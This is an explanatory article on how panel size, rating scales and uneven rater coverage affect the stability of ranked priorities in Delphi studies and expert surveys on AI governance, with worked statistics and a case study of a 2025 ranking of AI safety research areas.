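# How the number of experts and the rating scale affect ranked priorities in Delphi studies of AI governance

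## What is a Delphi priority list, and what does a robustness check test?

A Delphi study is a survey in which a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions more than once and sees a summary of the panel's answers before each new round. Researchers in AI governance use it to rank risks, policies or research areas (the items) by importance, usually because nobody has data that would settle the order directly. The resulting priority list ranks the items by the panel's combined answers.

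Before treating the gap between an AI risk ranked third and one ranked eighth as a finding, a funder or regulator needs to know whether a different panel, or the same panel with different answer options, would have produced the same order. Rankings can change considerably. When Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI ranked eighth by the number who chose it as a top-three concern and twentieth by rated severity, though only experts in that area rated its severity. In a robustness check, an analyst changes one choice that could reasonably have been different and sees whether the order stays the same.

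### How a Delphi study runs

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for the US Air Force in the late 1940s and early 1950s. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023), they first used it to ask military experts how likely, frequent and intense a Soviet attack might be. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first journal article to describe the method, and it gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Medical researchers now use the method most, so much of the evidence about how Delphi panels behave comes from health research.

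*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical procedure. The researchers who run the panel often begin with open questions and turn the replies into a fixed set of items. Working alone, each expert then rates every item and explains the ratings. The researchers send each expert an anonymous summary of the group's ratings, typically a middle value and a measure of spread for each item, along with the expert's own earlier answers and an overview of the reasons others gave. The experts keep or revise their answers, and the cycle repeats. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version with four questionnaires, in which experts whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the answers had to defend or reconsider them.

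The rounds end when the answers stop changing, when the panel reaches a level of agreement that the conveners chose, or after a fixed number of rounds. Shang reports that more than 70% of Delphi studies use a fixed number. That choice is defensible. Khodyakov and colleagues write that two or three rounds generally suffice, and that further rounds drive some experts away and tempt the rest to agree just to finish.

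Delphi studies keep answers anonymous so that forceful or senior people don't sway the group. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) compared anonymous questionnaires with face-to-face discussion, using two groups of five graduate students who alternated between the two methods. The questionnaire median was closer to the true answer on 13 of 20 questions, and the face-to-face consensus was closer on 7. That result is not statistically significant on its own, but several other experiments he reported had results in the same direction.

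Conveners have modified the Delphi procedure in many ways, so a minimum definition is useful. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), a review of 287 studies, defines the minimum as people with specialised knowledge, at least two rounds or chances to respond, and feedback to which the experts can react. A survey that experts answer only once is therefore not a Delphi study, even if it produces the same kind of list and the order is open to the same doubts.

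### From nine answers to third place

Suppose nine experts rate the item "theft of model weights" (copying the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model) on a scale from 1 (low priority) to 5 (high priority). In the first round they answer 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5. After reading the feedback, one expert moves from 1 to 3, one from 3 to 4, and one from 5 to 4. The final answers are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5.

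The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, or 36 / 9 = 4.00. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here the fifth of nine, which is 4. In the first round the median was also 4, but the mean was only 3.78 because a single answer of 1 lowered the mean without changing the median. The conveners calculate the mean for every item and rank the items by it. If the five items have means of 4.33, 4.11, 4.00, 3.89 and 3.67, theft of model weights ranks third. If one of the experts who gave it a 5 had given it a 3 instead, its mean would be 3.78 and it would rank fourth.

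A scale from 1 to 5 is ordinal, which means that its answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. An answer of 5 means more than an answer of 4, but nobody has shown that the step between them equals the step from 1 to 2, as a mean assumes. Shang concludes that conveners should use the median for such data instead of the mean. This is the standard view, but it can make items hard to rank. When nine experts all answer on a five-point scale, the median can take only five values, and all five items in the example could easily have a median of 4, which would leave them tied.

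The mean and the median are aggregation rules, or ways of turning individual answers into one score, and switching between them can change the order without anyone changing an answer. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007), twelve health students ranked eight statements about teamwork by importance over three rounds. In the last round, statement 3 came sixth and statement 8 came last by the median, but they swapped places when the mean was used.

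Those students were ranking, which is a different task from rating. An expert who rates five items may answer 5, 5, 4, 2, 2. If asked to rank the same items from first to fifth, the expert has to separate the two 5s, even if the expert sees no difference between them. If asked for a top three, the expert names three items without ordering them. An item's score is then the share of experts who named it, so an item named by four of nine experts scores 44%. Conveners sometimes prefer ranking because it is less work for the panel than rating each item on several criteria.

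Two further quantities describe how far the answers spread and how far the mean can be trusted. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the individual answers from their mean. For *n* answers *x* with mean *m*,

s = √[ Σ(x − m)² / (n − 1) ].

In the final round, five experts are at the mean and four are one point away, so the standard deviation is s = √(4/8) ≈ 0.71. The standard error is the typical distance between a panel's mean and the mean of the population of experts the panel comes from. Analysts estimate it as s/√n, which here is 0.71/√9 ≈ 0.24. Quadrupling the panel to 36 experts with the same standard deviation would halve the standard error to about 0.12.

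The ratings from one panel can be used to estimate how much the mean rating would vary across similar panels. This estimate, the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of panelists. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, checks the formula with an imaginary survey of 36 people whose blood-sugar levels have a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives a standard error of 30/6 = 5, and the means of 10,000 simulated samples had a standard deviation of 5.01.

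In the invented list, theft of model weights leads the fourth item by 0.11, less than half the standard error of its mean. The comparison is rough because the same nine people rated both items, and an expert who rates everything high raises both means. Still, third place looks much less secure than it did. The formula also assumes a random sample, but conveners choose Delphi panelists for their expertise and often from people they can reach. The standard error therefore measures chance variation in sampling but not bias in whom the conveners invite.

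### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Consensus means that agreement among the experts meets a threshold set by the conveners. In 81% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the threshold was a percentage, such as three-quarters of the panel answering 4 or 5. Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, counted 15 types of measure for consensus or stability and found that some researchers had misapplied the statistical tests. One common measure is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly experts rank the items. The choice of measure can change the result. When Khodyakov and colleagues tried five broad types, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

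Stability between rounds means that the same experts give the same answers again, whether or not they agree with one another. In the student panel of Holey and colleagues, statement 6 had a median importance rank of 7 in both the second and third rounds, and individual ranks ran from 3 to 8 in both. Weighted kappa, which measures how far people repeat their own earlier answers beyond what chance would produce, was 0.64 out of a possible 1. The students' answers were therefore fairly stable, even though the students disagreed with one another. Khodyakov and colleagues consider such stable disagreement a worthwhile result, and report that some methodologists would end the rounds once answers are stable and only then look for consensus.

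The percentage who agree can also change between rounds because the number of respondents changes. Agreement with another of the students' statements fell from 70% to 59% between the second and third rounds, but seven students agreed both times. Ten students answered in the second round and twelve in the third.

Ranking stability is how little the order changes when the experts, the scale or the aggregation rule change. Unlike the other two, it concerns answers that nobody has collected, such as what other experts would have said, or what the same experts would have said on another form. Dalkey compared the reliability of a panel to the reproducibility of an experiment, and thought that another analyst with different experts ought to get similar results. To test this, he drew pairs of groups at random from his respondents and correlated the two groups' medians over twenty questions. The medians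 matched more closely when the groups were larger. However, his questions had numerical answers, and two panels whose estimates match closely may still rank closely spaced items differently.

Accuracy is how closely the panel's answer matches the facts. Dalkey could measure it because he asked students almanac questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80, so feedback helped on balance. But the answers converged faster than they became more accurate, so the narrower spread was not a reliable sign of greater knowledge. Dalkey judged that there had been too much convergence. Sackman (1974) was harsher in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, and called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.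 A list of future AI risks cannot yet be checked against known answers.

Four invented items show how an item can have some of these properties without the others. Ten experts rate each item from 1 to 5, and in the final round everyone repeats their answer from the round before, so all four items are perfectly stable between those two rounds.

| Item | Final answers | Mean | Answers within one point of the median |
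|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine 4s, one 5 | 4.1 | 10 of 10 |
| B | ten 4s | 4.0 | 10 of 10 |
| C | five 5s, five 2s | 3.5 | 0 of 10 |
| D | five 4s, five 1s | 2.5 | 0 of 10 |

The experts agree closely on A and B, but the order of the two items depends on one person. If the expert who gave A a 5 were replaced by one who gave A a 3 and B a 4, A's mean would drop to 3.9, below B's. Agreement that two items both matter is weak evidence about which matters more. If anything, it makes the order harder to establish, because it brings the means closer together.

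C and D are the reverse case. The panel splits evenly on both, which no sensible threshold would count as consensus. But suppose the five experts who gave C a 5 gave D a 4, and the five who gave C a 2 gave D a 1. Every expert then rates C one point above D, so the mean and median of any panel drawn from these ten people will put C first too. This order may still be wrong. If D does more harm, all ten experts are mistaken, and adding more experts who think as they do would not correct the order.

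Suppose the same ten people instead use a scale with three answers, and those who would have answered 1 or 2 choose "low" while those who would have answered 4 or 5 choose "high". C and D then each receive five "high" and five "low" answers, so they tie. Changing the scale has removed an order that no change of experts could alter.

A robustness check on a priority list must therefore test separately whether the order changes with the experts and whether it changes with the rating scale, since a good result on one test is no substitute for the other. For the experts, Khodyakov and colleagues recommend the most direct test, which is to assign similar experts at random to two or more panels, run the same procedure with each, and compare the results. For the scale, they warn only that fewer answer options make consensus more likely and that such consensus may be an artefact of the form. Testing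 how the scale affects the order requires comparable experts to rate the same items on different scales.

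## How easily can chance reorder a list when few experts rate each item?

If conveners ran the same study twice, with two panels picked at random from the same field, the average ratings would differ a little and some items would probably change places. Chance is more likely to put two items in the wrong order when the real difference between them is small, when few experts rate them, and when those experts disagree widely about how the two compare.

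### The reversal probability of two items

Suppose every qualified expert in a field has rated items A and B, and A's mean is higher by δ. A panel is a random sample of *n* of those experts. The gap between the panel's two means is the average, across panelists, of A's rating minus B's. If that average is below zero, the panel wrongly ranks B above A.

From one random panel to the next, that average varies around δ with a standard error of σ_d/√n, where σ_d is the standard deviation of the individual differences. Averages of more than a few answers follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The reversal probability, meaning the chance that a panel puts the two items in the opposite order to the whole population of experts, is therefore about

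Φ(−δ√n / σ_d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the true gap δ between two items is 0.3 points on a five-point scale and σ_d is 1.41. With ten experts, δ√n/σ_d is 0.3 × 3.16 / 1.41 = 0.67, and Φ(−0.67) is about 25%, so one panel in four would rank the items in the wrong order. This risk falls to 12% with thirty experts and 2% with a hundred. Solving for n at a 5% risk gives n = (1.645 σ_d/δ)², or about 60 experts here. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, a gap one-third as large needs nine times as many experts.

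| True gap | 10 experts | 30 experts | 100 experts | Experts needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 35% | 24% | about 540 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 12% | 2% | about 60 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | under 0.1% | about 22 |

The value 1.41 is √2. It applies when the ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 1 and each expert's rating of A is independent of their rating of B. A standard deviation of 1 is slightly high compared with the one AI list that allows a direct comparison. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants rated the importance of AI security projects from 1 to 5. They scored the projects only once, so this was not a Delphi study. Across 68 projects, the standard deviations ran from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89. With 14 experts and a true gap of 0.3, the average standard deviation gives a reversal probability of 19%, and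 the lowest and highest give 6% and 28%. These probabilities apply to a list ordered by plain means, whereas Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to another scale before ranking the projects.

The assumption that the two ratings are unrelated matters more. If both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, then σ_d = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Experts who rate one item high often rate everything high, which makes ρ positive and the comparison easier by reducing σ_d. With σ = 1 and a gap of 0.3, holding the risk of reversal to 5% takes about 30 experts when ρ is 0.5 and about 90 when ρ is −0.5. A negative correlation is possible in AI governance, for example between a present-day harm and a speculative catastrophe, if the people who worry about one regard the other as a distraction. The invented items C and D in the previous section are at the opposite extreme, because every expert rated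 them exactly one point apart and σ_d was therefore zero.

The formula is only approximate for small panels, partly because whole-number ratings produce ties. In the example with ten experts, a finer calculation shows that about 22% of panels would reverse the two items and 7% would tie, so the 25% figure includes about half of the ties. The formula also requires the true gap, but conveners know only the gap they observed. If two items are truly equal, each has a 50% chance of ranking higher, ignoring ties, however many experts take part.

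The formula treats panelists' ratings as independent, which is reasonable in the first round of a Delphi study but not after everyone has seen the same summary of the group's answers. Feedback draws the ratings together, which shrinks σ_d and makes a reversal appear less likely. But another panel would have seen a different summary and might have converged on a different value. Dalkey's almanac experiments give reason to take this seriously, because answers converged faster than they became accurate. First-round ratings are therefore the safer basis for the calculation.

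The risk of misordering single pairs adds up over a list. A list of 20 items spaced 0.1 points apart has 19 neighbouring pairs. Under the table's assumptions, ten experts would reverse about eight of those pairs on average, and even a hundred experts would reverse between four and five. Ten experts would almost never place the bottom item above the top one, because they are 1.9 points apart. The broad order of a list can therefore be right even when many adjacent ranks are wrong. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a large evaluation of computer-generated speech in Indian languages. With 100 to 200 raters, the order of the speech systems had a rank correlation of 0.95 or more with the order from the full evaluation, where 1 means identical orders. The paper still advises caution about small differences between neighbouring systems.

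### When different experts rate different items

So far, every expert has rated both items. Experts rarely rate every item on a long list, because nobody knows all the subjects well and few people will answer a hundred questions. Organizers therefore let experts rate only the items they know about, as Saeri and colleagues did for the severity of AI risks.

When different experts rate different items, differences in their strictness no longer cancel out. Suppose a lenient expert would give item A a 5 and item B a 4, while a strict expert would give them a 3 and a 2. If both experts rate both items, A leads by 4 to 3 on average. If the strict expert rates only A and the lenient expert rates only B, B leads by 4 to 3, even though both experts consider A more important.

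With separate groups of n_A and n_B experts, the uncertainty of the two means combines, and the reversal probability becomes

Φ(−δ / √(σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B)).

Suppose that half the variance in ratings comes from some experts being generally stricter or more lenient than others. When the same experts rate two items, that half cancels out of the comparison, and 30 experts are enough to reduce the risk of reversing a 0.3-point gap to 5%. If a separate group rates each item, each group needs 60 experts to reach the same risk, for a total of 120.

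If three experts rate item A and sixteen rate item B, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, the combined standard error is √(1/3 + 1/16) = 0.63, and a 0.3-point gap has a 32% chance of reversal. Increasing the sixteen to a thousand would lower that chance only to about 30%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three ratings of A. Conveners who want a more reliable order would gain more by inviting another expert who can rate A.

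The best measurements of this effect come from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. For each document, the same three translators judged every system. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and counted how often every statistically significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. The English–German rankings were roughly twice as stable when a single rater judged all the systems' versions of a document as when the simulation assigned raters freely, because free assignment may give one system's output mostly to a lenient rater and so raise its score.

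Another statistical remedy is to subtract each rater's mean from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. This helped most in the studies where different people had rated different systems, which were also the studies that needed it most. In the English–Chinese data, it could fully make up for the free assignment.

The remedy is harder to apply to a survey of AI experts. Riley and colleagues could assume that each translator received a broadly similar mix of work. An expert who chooses which areas to rate, and gives them all a 5, may be lenient or may work on the most important problems. Subtracting that expert's mean removes the effect of leniency, but also the real difference in importance that the survey was meant to find. Asking every respondent to rate a few common items would help, since those ratings would show who is strict. Gekker and colleagues avoided most of the problem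 by giving the whole list to the same 14 people, though they could skip projects.

### Why items with few raters collect at both ends

The mean of three ratings has more than twice the standard error of the mean of sixteen. Items with few raters therefore tend to land further from their true values, in both directions, so they are overrepresented near the top and bottom of a sorted list.

Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, collected cases in which people overlooked this consequence of dividing by √n. For example, the US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, but so are those with the highest rates, so the low rates don't show that country life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death can move the rate from one extreme to the other.

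Wainer and Harris Zwerling found the same pattern in reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, when one or two would be expected by chance. Advocates of small schools had cited such results, and large foundations had paid to break up big schools. But nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest, and overall there was no relation between size and score. Among older pupils, small schools were again overrepresented at both extremes, but larger schools did better on average. So an excess of small groups at both extremes doesn't rule out a real difference between small and large groups.

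A short rating scale makes extreme averages especially likely. If half the experts in a field would answer 5 and half would answer 4, the true mean is 4.5. The chance that a randomly chosen panel would all answer 5, producing a perfect score, is one in eight with three experts and one in 65,536 with sixteen.

### Why the top score tends to be too high

Each item's mean rating is its true value plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative. But once the list is sorted, the average error of first-placed items is above zero, because they rank first partly because their true values are high and partly because their errors happened to be positive.

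*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, they should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. When all the items are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest mean is on average 0.85 standard errors too high among three items and about 2.4 among 76. If each of the 76 items had five raters and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.89, the standard error would be 0.4, and the leading item would appear almost a whole point better than it is.

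Real items differ in value, and one that is well ahead of the rest doesn't need luck to come first. In a 2007 correction to one of their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the top item is overestimated less when the true values are further apart. Priority lists are most exposed to this overestimation when the leading items are close together, which is also when their order is least certain.

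*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that choosing the top item may still be the best available decision, even if the person choosing is wrong about how good the result will be. The post compares this to the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

When items have different numbers of raters, though, the highest mean may not even be the best choice. A standard correction pulls each item's mean *x* towards the average *m* of all the items, and pulls harder when there are fewer ratings:

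corrected value = m + w(x − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across items. Wainer lists an early version of this formula, Kelley's equation, among equations that are dangerous to people who don't know them. An item with very few raters keeps little of its lead, so a lower-ranked item with more raters may overtake it.

### A ranking of 76 AI research areas

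All of this applies to the priority list in O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025). They wanted to tell funders which technical research on the reliability and security of AI would do the most good. They ran a single-round survey, not a Delphi study. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written relevant papers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

The survey covered 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they didn't know. They rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an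 extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two mean ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

Respondents submitted 546 assessments, about ten each and 5.2 per area. The ranking excluded every area with two or fewer ratings on either question, which removed 29 areas and left 76. The 29 included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models. Too few people rated these subjects, so their absence from the ranking does not indicate low priority.

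The top-ranked area was "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which means forecasting the new abilities that AI models acquire as developers make them larger. Three experts rated its importance, with a mean of 5.00, and four rated its tractability, with a mean of 4.25, for a score of 21.25. If one of the three had skipped the importance question, the area would have dropped out of the ranking.

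Changing one or two answers, and leaving every other area alone, has these effects:

| Change to the first-placed area | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.25 | 1 |
| One importance rating falls from 5 to 4 | 19.83 | 3 |
| One importance rating falls from 5 to 3 | 18.42 | 6 |
| One tractability rating falls by a point | 20.00 | 3 |
| One rating of each kind falls by a point | 18.67 | 5 |

Changing one expert's importance rating by one point changes this area's score by 1.42 points. The sixth-place area, on detecting abilities that AI models have but tests have missed, had 16 raters, and the same change would move its score by 0.27 points. Lowering one rating by a point would still drop it to seventh, because the scores around it are so close.

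The usual formula for the standard error fails for the top area because its three raters gave identical answers. Their standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the importance score were exact. Using the average standard deviation of 0.89 from Gekker and colleagues gives a more plausible standard error of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for an area with sixteen raters. A fall of 0.51 in importance would put the area fifth. The mean of 5.00 can only be exactly right or too high, because 5 is the highest possible answer.

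The ranking follows Wainer's pattern quite closely. Nine of the 76 areas had only three ratings on at least one question. They rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 73rd, 74th, 75th and 76th, with none in the 55 places between 12th and 68th. The five areas with 14 to 16 raters rank 6th, 14th, 22nd, 24th and 25th. None of these five is at either extreme, but all are in the upper third, so the areas with the most raters may well be better than average, much like Wainer's larger high schools.

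Experts' actual views, or how strictly they rate, could also explain these ranks. The bottom three areas all concern the theory of deep learning, such as why very large networks generalise well, and experts may really doubt that this work would prevent disasters. However, respondents chose whole categories, so the three ratings for each of these areas may come from the same three people. If those three rate strictly, all three areas would rank low. The first-placed area belongs to a category of seven, of which four had too few ratings to rank and the other two came 12th and 70th. That spread makes it unlikely that the area came first because its raters were lenient across the whole category, but its rank still rests on only three ratings.

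Correcting for small numbers of raters cuts the first-placed area's lead in importance over the sixth-placed area from more than 0.6 to about 0.1. The 76 areas average about 3.8 for importance. Suppose their true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible because the published means have one of 0.66 and part of that is noise. If the standard deviation of individual ratings is again 0.89, the first-placed area's importance drops from 5.00 to about 4.4, while that of the sixth-placed area, which had 16 raters, drops only from 4.38 to about 4.3.

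O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the modest sample and uneven coverage limit statistical confidence, that the results are "directional", and that readers should treat the survey as "one piece of evidence among many". They also printed the number of raters beside every mean, which made the calculations above possible. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the survey, urges Congress and federal agencies to consider funding the most promising areas in its web summary, *Expert Survey*, but the summary omits both the rater numbers and the caveats.

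There is still a good case for publishing such a list. Earlier overviews described the field without ranking its parts, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that without a ranking, funders and newcomers tend to follow the most visible laboratories and current fashions. A noisy list may be a better guide. Some of its broader patterns also rest on more answers than any single rank does. Six of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous abilities, and every area on interactions between multiple AI systems ranked in the top 30. But these patterns are less reliable than they look, because the same few specialists rated most of the areas in a category. Respondents were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own subjects.

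More respondents would help, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested paying people to take part and keeping a continuously updated version. No later edition seems to have followed. The newer agenda by Gekker and colleagues covers different items, so it cannot serve as a repeat. Giving each of the 105 areas the 60 raters needed for a 0.3-point gap would take 6,300 assessments. At about ten assessments per person, that is about 610 respondents, more than O'Brien and colleagues invited.

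## How many experts have Delphi panels needed for stable results?

Few Delphi panels have close to 60 experts per item. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of panels that selected measures of healthcare quality. The median panel had 17 members, and the middle half of panels had between 11 and 31. Under the assumptions of the previous section, 17 experts would put two items with a true gap of 0.3 points in the wrong order about one time in five.

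Conveners can't use the reversal formula to decide how many experts to invite, because they don't know the gaps between items in advance. Some researchers have therefore drawn new panels from the answers to finished surveys and checked how much the results changed. Nearly all of this work comes from health research.

### Where the usual numbers come from

Shang recommends 8 to 23 experts. The lower figure reflects common practice in Delphi studies, and the upper one matches a single resampling study from 2005. Naqvi and colleagues give 10 to 30 experts for panels from one discipline and 30 or more for mixed panels, sometimes up to 60 or 90, so that each group has enough members. They say that these figures describe what has proved workable and that a smaller panel can still be valid.

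Much of the other advice on panel size is based on convenience. In clinical trials, researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate a treatment's effect, a task related to Delphi. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reports that most protocols for this task recommend 4 to 10 experts because larger groups are hard to manage, and that few studies explain how they chose their number of experts. *Competence required while caring for people living with mental illness*, a Delphi study of ambulance care, repeats the common claim that having more than 30 panelists seldom improves results.

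Conveners also have to allow for dropout. *Developing principles for sharing information about potential trial intervention benefits and harms* aimed for 20 people in each group partly because half might leave between rounds. A recommended panel size is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which round it applies to.

### Dalkey's random groups

The claim about 30 experts conflicts with some of the oldest evidence. In his almanac experiments at RAND, Dalkey formed artificial groups of different sizes by randomly drawing from the students' answers, then measured how far each group's median was from the correct answer. The average error was still falling at 29 members, the largest group he had.

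Those group sizes don't apply directly to a priority list. Students' answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, whereas two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points. Dalkey also warned that small advisory groups are probably never random samples of the available experts.

Larger groups reduce only the error that comes from chance. Dalkey calculated how large the errors would be if the students' answers scattered randomly around the truth, and the actual errors were clearly larger. He attributed the excess to bias, meaning that the students tended to be wrong in the same direction.

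### What resampling 23 experts can show

The upper end of Shang's recommended range, 23 experts, matches the panel size in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (2005). Akins, Tolson and Cole had run a three-round Delphi study to choose safety procedures for US hospitals. Only about 100 people in the country met their criteria, which included knowledge of a national quality award. They wanted at least 15 replies and expected about 70% of those invited to respond, so they recruited 23 to allow for people who might not answer, and all 23 replied.

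Akins and colleagues tested the stability of expert ratings of 54 items on a scale from 1 to 4. They took the first-round answers, where opinions varied most, and used a bootstrap, drawing first 1,000 and then 2,000 new panels at random from the same experts, with repeats allowed. For each item, they compared the original mean, standard deviation and 95% confidence interval with those of the resampled data, along with a mean that left out the most extreme answers. Almost all the means matched to within 0.01, and Akins and colleagues concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results.

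The average across many resampled panels was bound to match the original mean because every panel was drawn from the same 23 people. The same would happen with a panel of five. Akins and colleagues describe the resampled sets as larger samples, of 1,001 and 2,001, but each entry behaves like the mean of a 23-person panel rather than an additional expert's answer. For the first item, the standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.12, which matches 0.57/√23. The procedure therefore measured the standard error of a 23-person panel and provided no information about what the other 77 or so qualified people would have said.

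Akins and colleagues also did not test the order of the items, which their figures suggest was fragile. The 54 mean ratings range from 2.53 to 3.65, so neighbouring items are on average 0.02 points apart, while the typical standard error is 0.14. Seven items tie at 3.39. The top item's confidence interval, 3.44 to 3.86, contains the means of ten other items. If one expert changed one rating by a point, that item's mean would move by about 0.04, twice the average distance between neighbours.

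The hospitals didn't need to rank the items, though. The final tool included every item that the panel considered important or very important, and 23 experts may well have been enough for that. A small field also makes the estimates slightly more precise. If the 23 had been drawn at random from a field of 100, the standard error would be about 12% lower than the usual formula gives, because the panel would contain nearly a quarter of the field.

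Later work has used the study to defend much smaller panels, including one on AI risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites it in support of a workshop with seven experts, but acknowledges that such a small number might make the results less reliable. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed with malware if it had a language model that could solve a given hacking exercise. They then discussed their estimates in two separate groups and estimated again. For one of the harder exercises, the three people who answered in the first group ended at 55% to 60%, and the two who answered in the second both ended at 33%. The first group thought such a model would greatly help unskilled criminals, while the second thought the exercises were too unlike real malware work. Resampling the answers from either group alone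 would have given a stable result without revealing that the other group disagreed.

### Drawing smaller panels from larger ones

A better test is to start with a large panel and check how well smaller ones reproduce its results. In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) did this with three international surveys whose panels mixed groups such as researchers, clinicians and patients. Two were used to develop guidelines for reporting clinical trials, one for trials that rely on indirect measures of benefit and one for trials of social and psychological treatments. The third was used to choose which outcomes to measure in burn care. The experts used nine- or ten-point scales, and the analysis covered only the first round.

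For each panel size, Manyara and colleagues drew 1,000 random panels, with replacement, and counted how many items had the same median as in the full survey. These are the typical percentages:

| Panel size | Indirect measures (175 people, 22 items) | Social treatments (333 people, 77 items) | Burn care (553 people, 88 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 30 | 73% | 68% | 78% | 73% |
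| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 200 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| 300 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |

Manyara and colleagues defined 80% as high replicability, and so recommended 60 to 80 participants. Other researchers now use this range as a target. *Establishing a core outcome set for use in trials of severe acute paediatric asthma exacerbation*, a study protocol, plans to recruit about 180 people so that 80 remain in the last round. *The COMBAT Project*, a protocol for a study of children with brain tumours, has a larger target of 80 professionals and 80 patients or carers after dropout.

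Panels of more than 30 experts do improve results, but there is no particular reason in the data to choose 60 or 80. On average, a panel of 20 missed 33% of the medians, a panel of 80 missed 16%, and a panel of 300 missed 9%. The miss rate roughly halves each time the panel size quadruples, much as the standard error does. A 90% standard would have led to a recommendation of 200 experts from the same table.

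It is also easier for a panel to reproduce medians than to reproduce a ranking. The burn-care survey had an odd number of respondents (553) and a nine-point scale, so its medians could take only nine values, and at least ten of its 88 items must have had the same median. A panel could therefore reproduce every median without determining how those items rank against each other.

The average share of items that reached consensus hardly depended on panel size. It was 69% with 20 people and 68% with 500, though it varied much more among small panels than among large ones. Manyara and colleagues counted these items but did not check whether they were the same ones each time. A small panel may therefore reach about as much consensus as a large one, but on different items.

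Their advice on stakeholder groups has weaker support. They suggest that 20 to 30 people per group may be enough, although panels of that size matched only 64% to 77% of a group's own medians. They justify the lower standard by arguing that groups tend to agree, and cite an analysis of the burn-care data that found more than 90% agreement between participants in richer and poorer countries. This argument would not hold in a field whose groups disagree more.

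### The top 20 of a ranked list

*Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens, 2016) tested how stable the ranked order itself was. The data came from a single-round survey, not a Delphi study, in which 91 experts judged 205 research ideas on newborn health. For each idea, the experts answered yes, no or not sure to five questions, such as whether the research could lead to an effective treatment. They left a question blank if they didn't know enough to answer it.

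Yoshida and colleagues criticised Akins and colleagues for generating large samples from so few people. They drew panels of 15 to 90 from their own 91 experts and compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the top 20 of all 91 experts. Chance would give an overlap of about two ideas. The typical overlap was 12 ideas for panels of 15 experts, 15 ideas for panels of 55, and 16 ideas for panels of 90. The rank correlation across all 205 ideas reached 0.95 with panels of 45.

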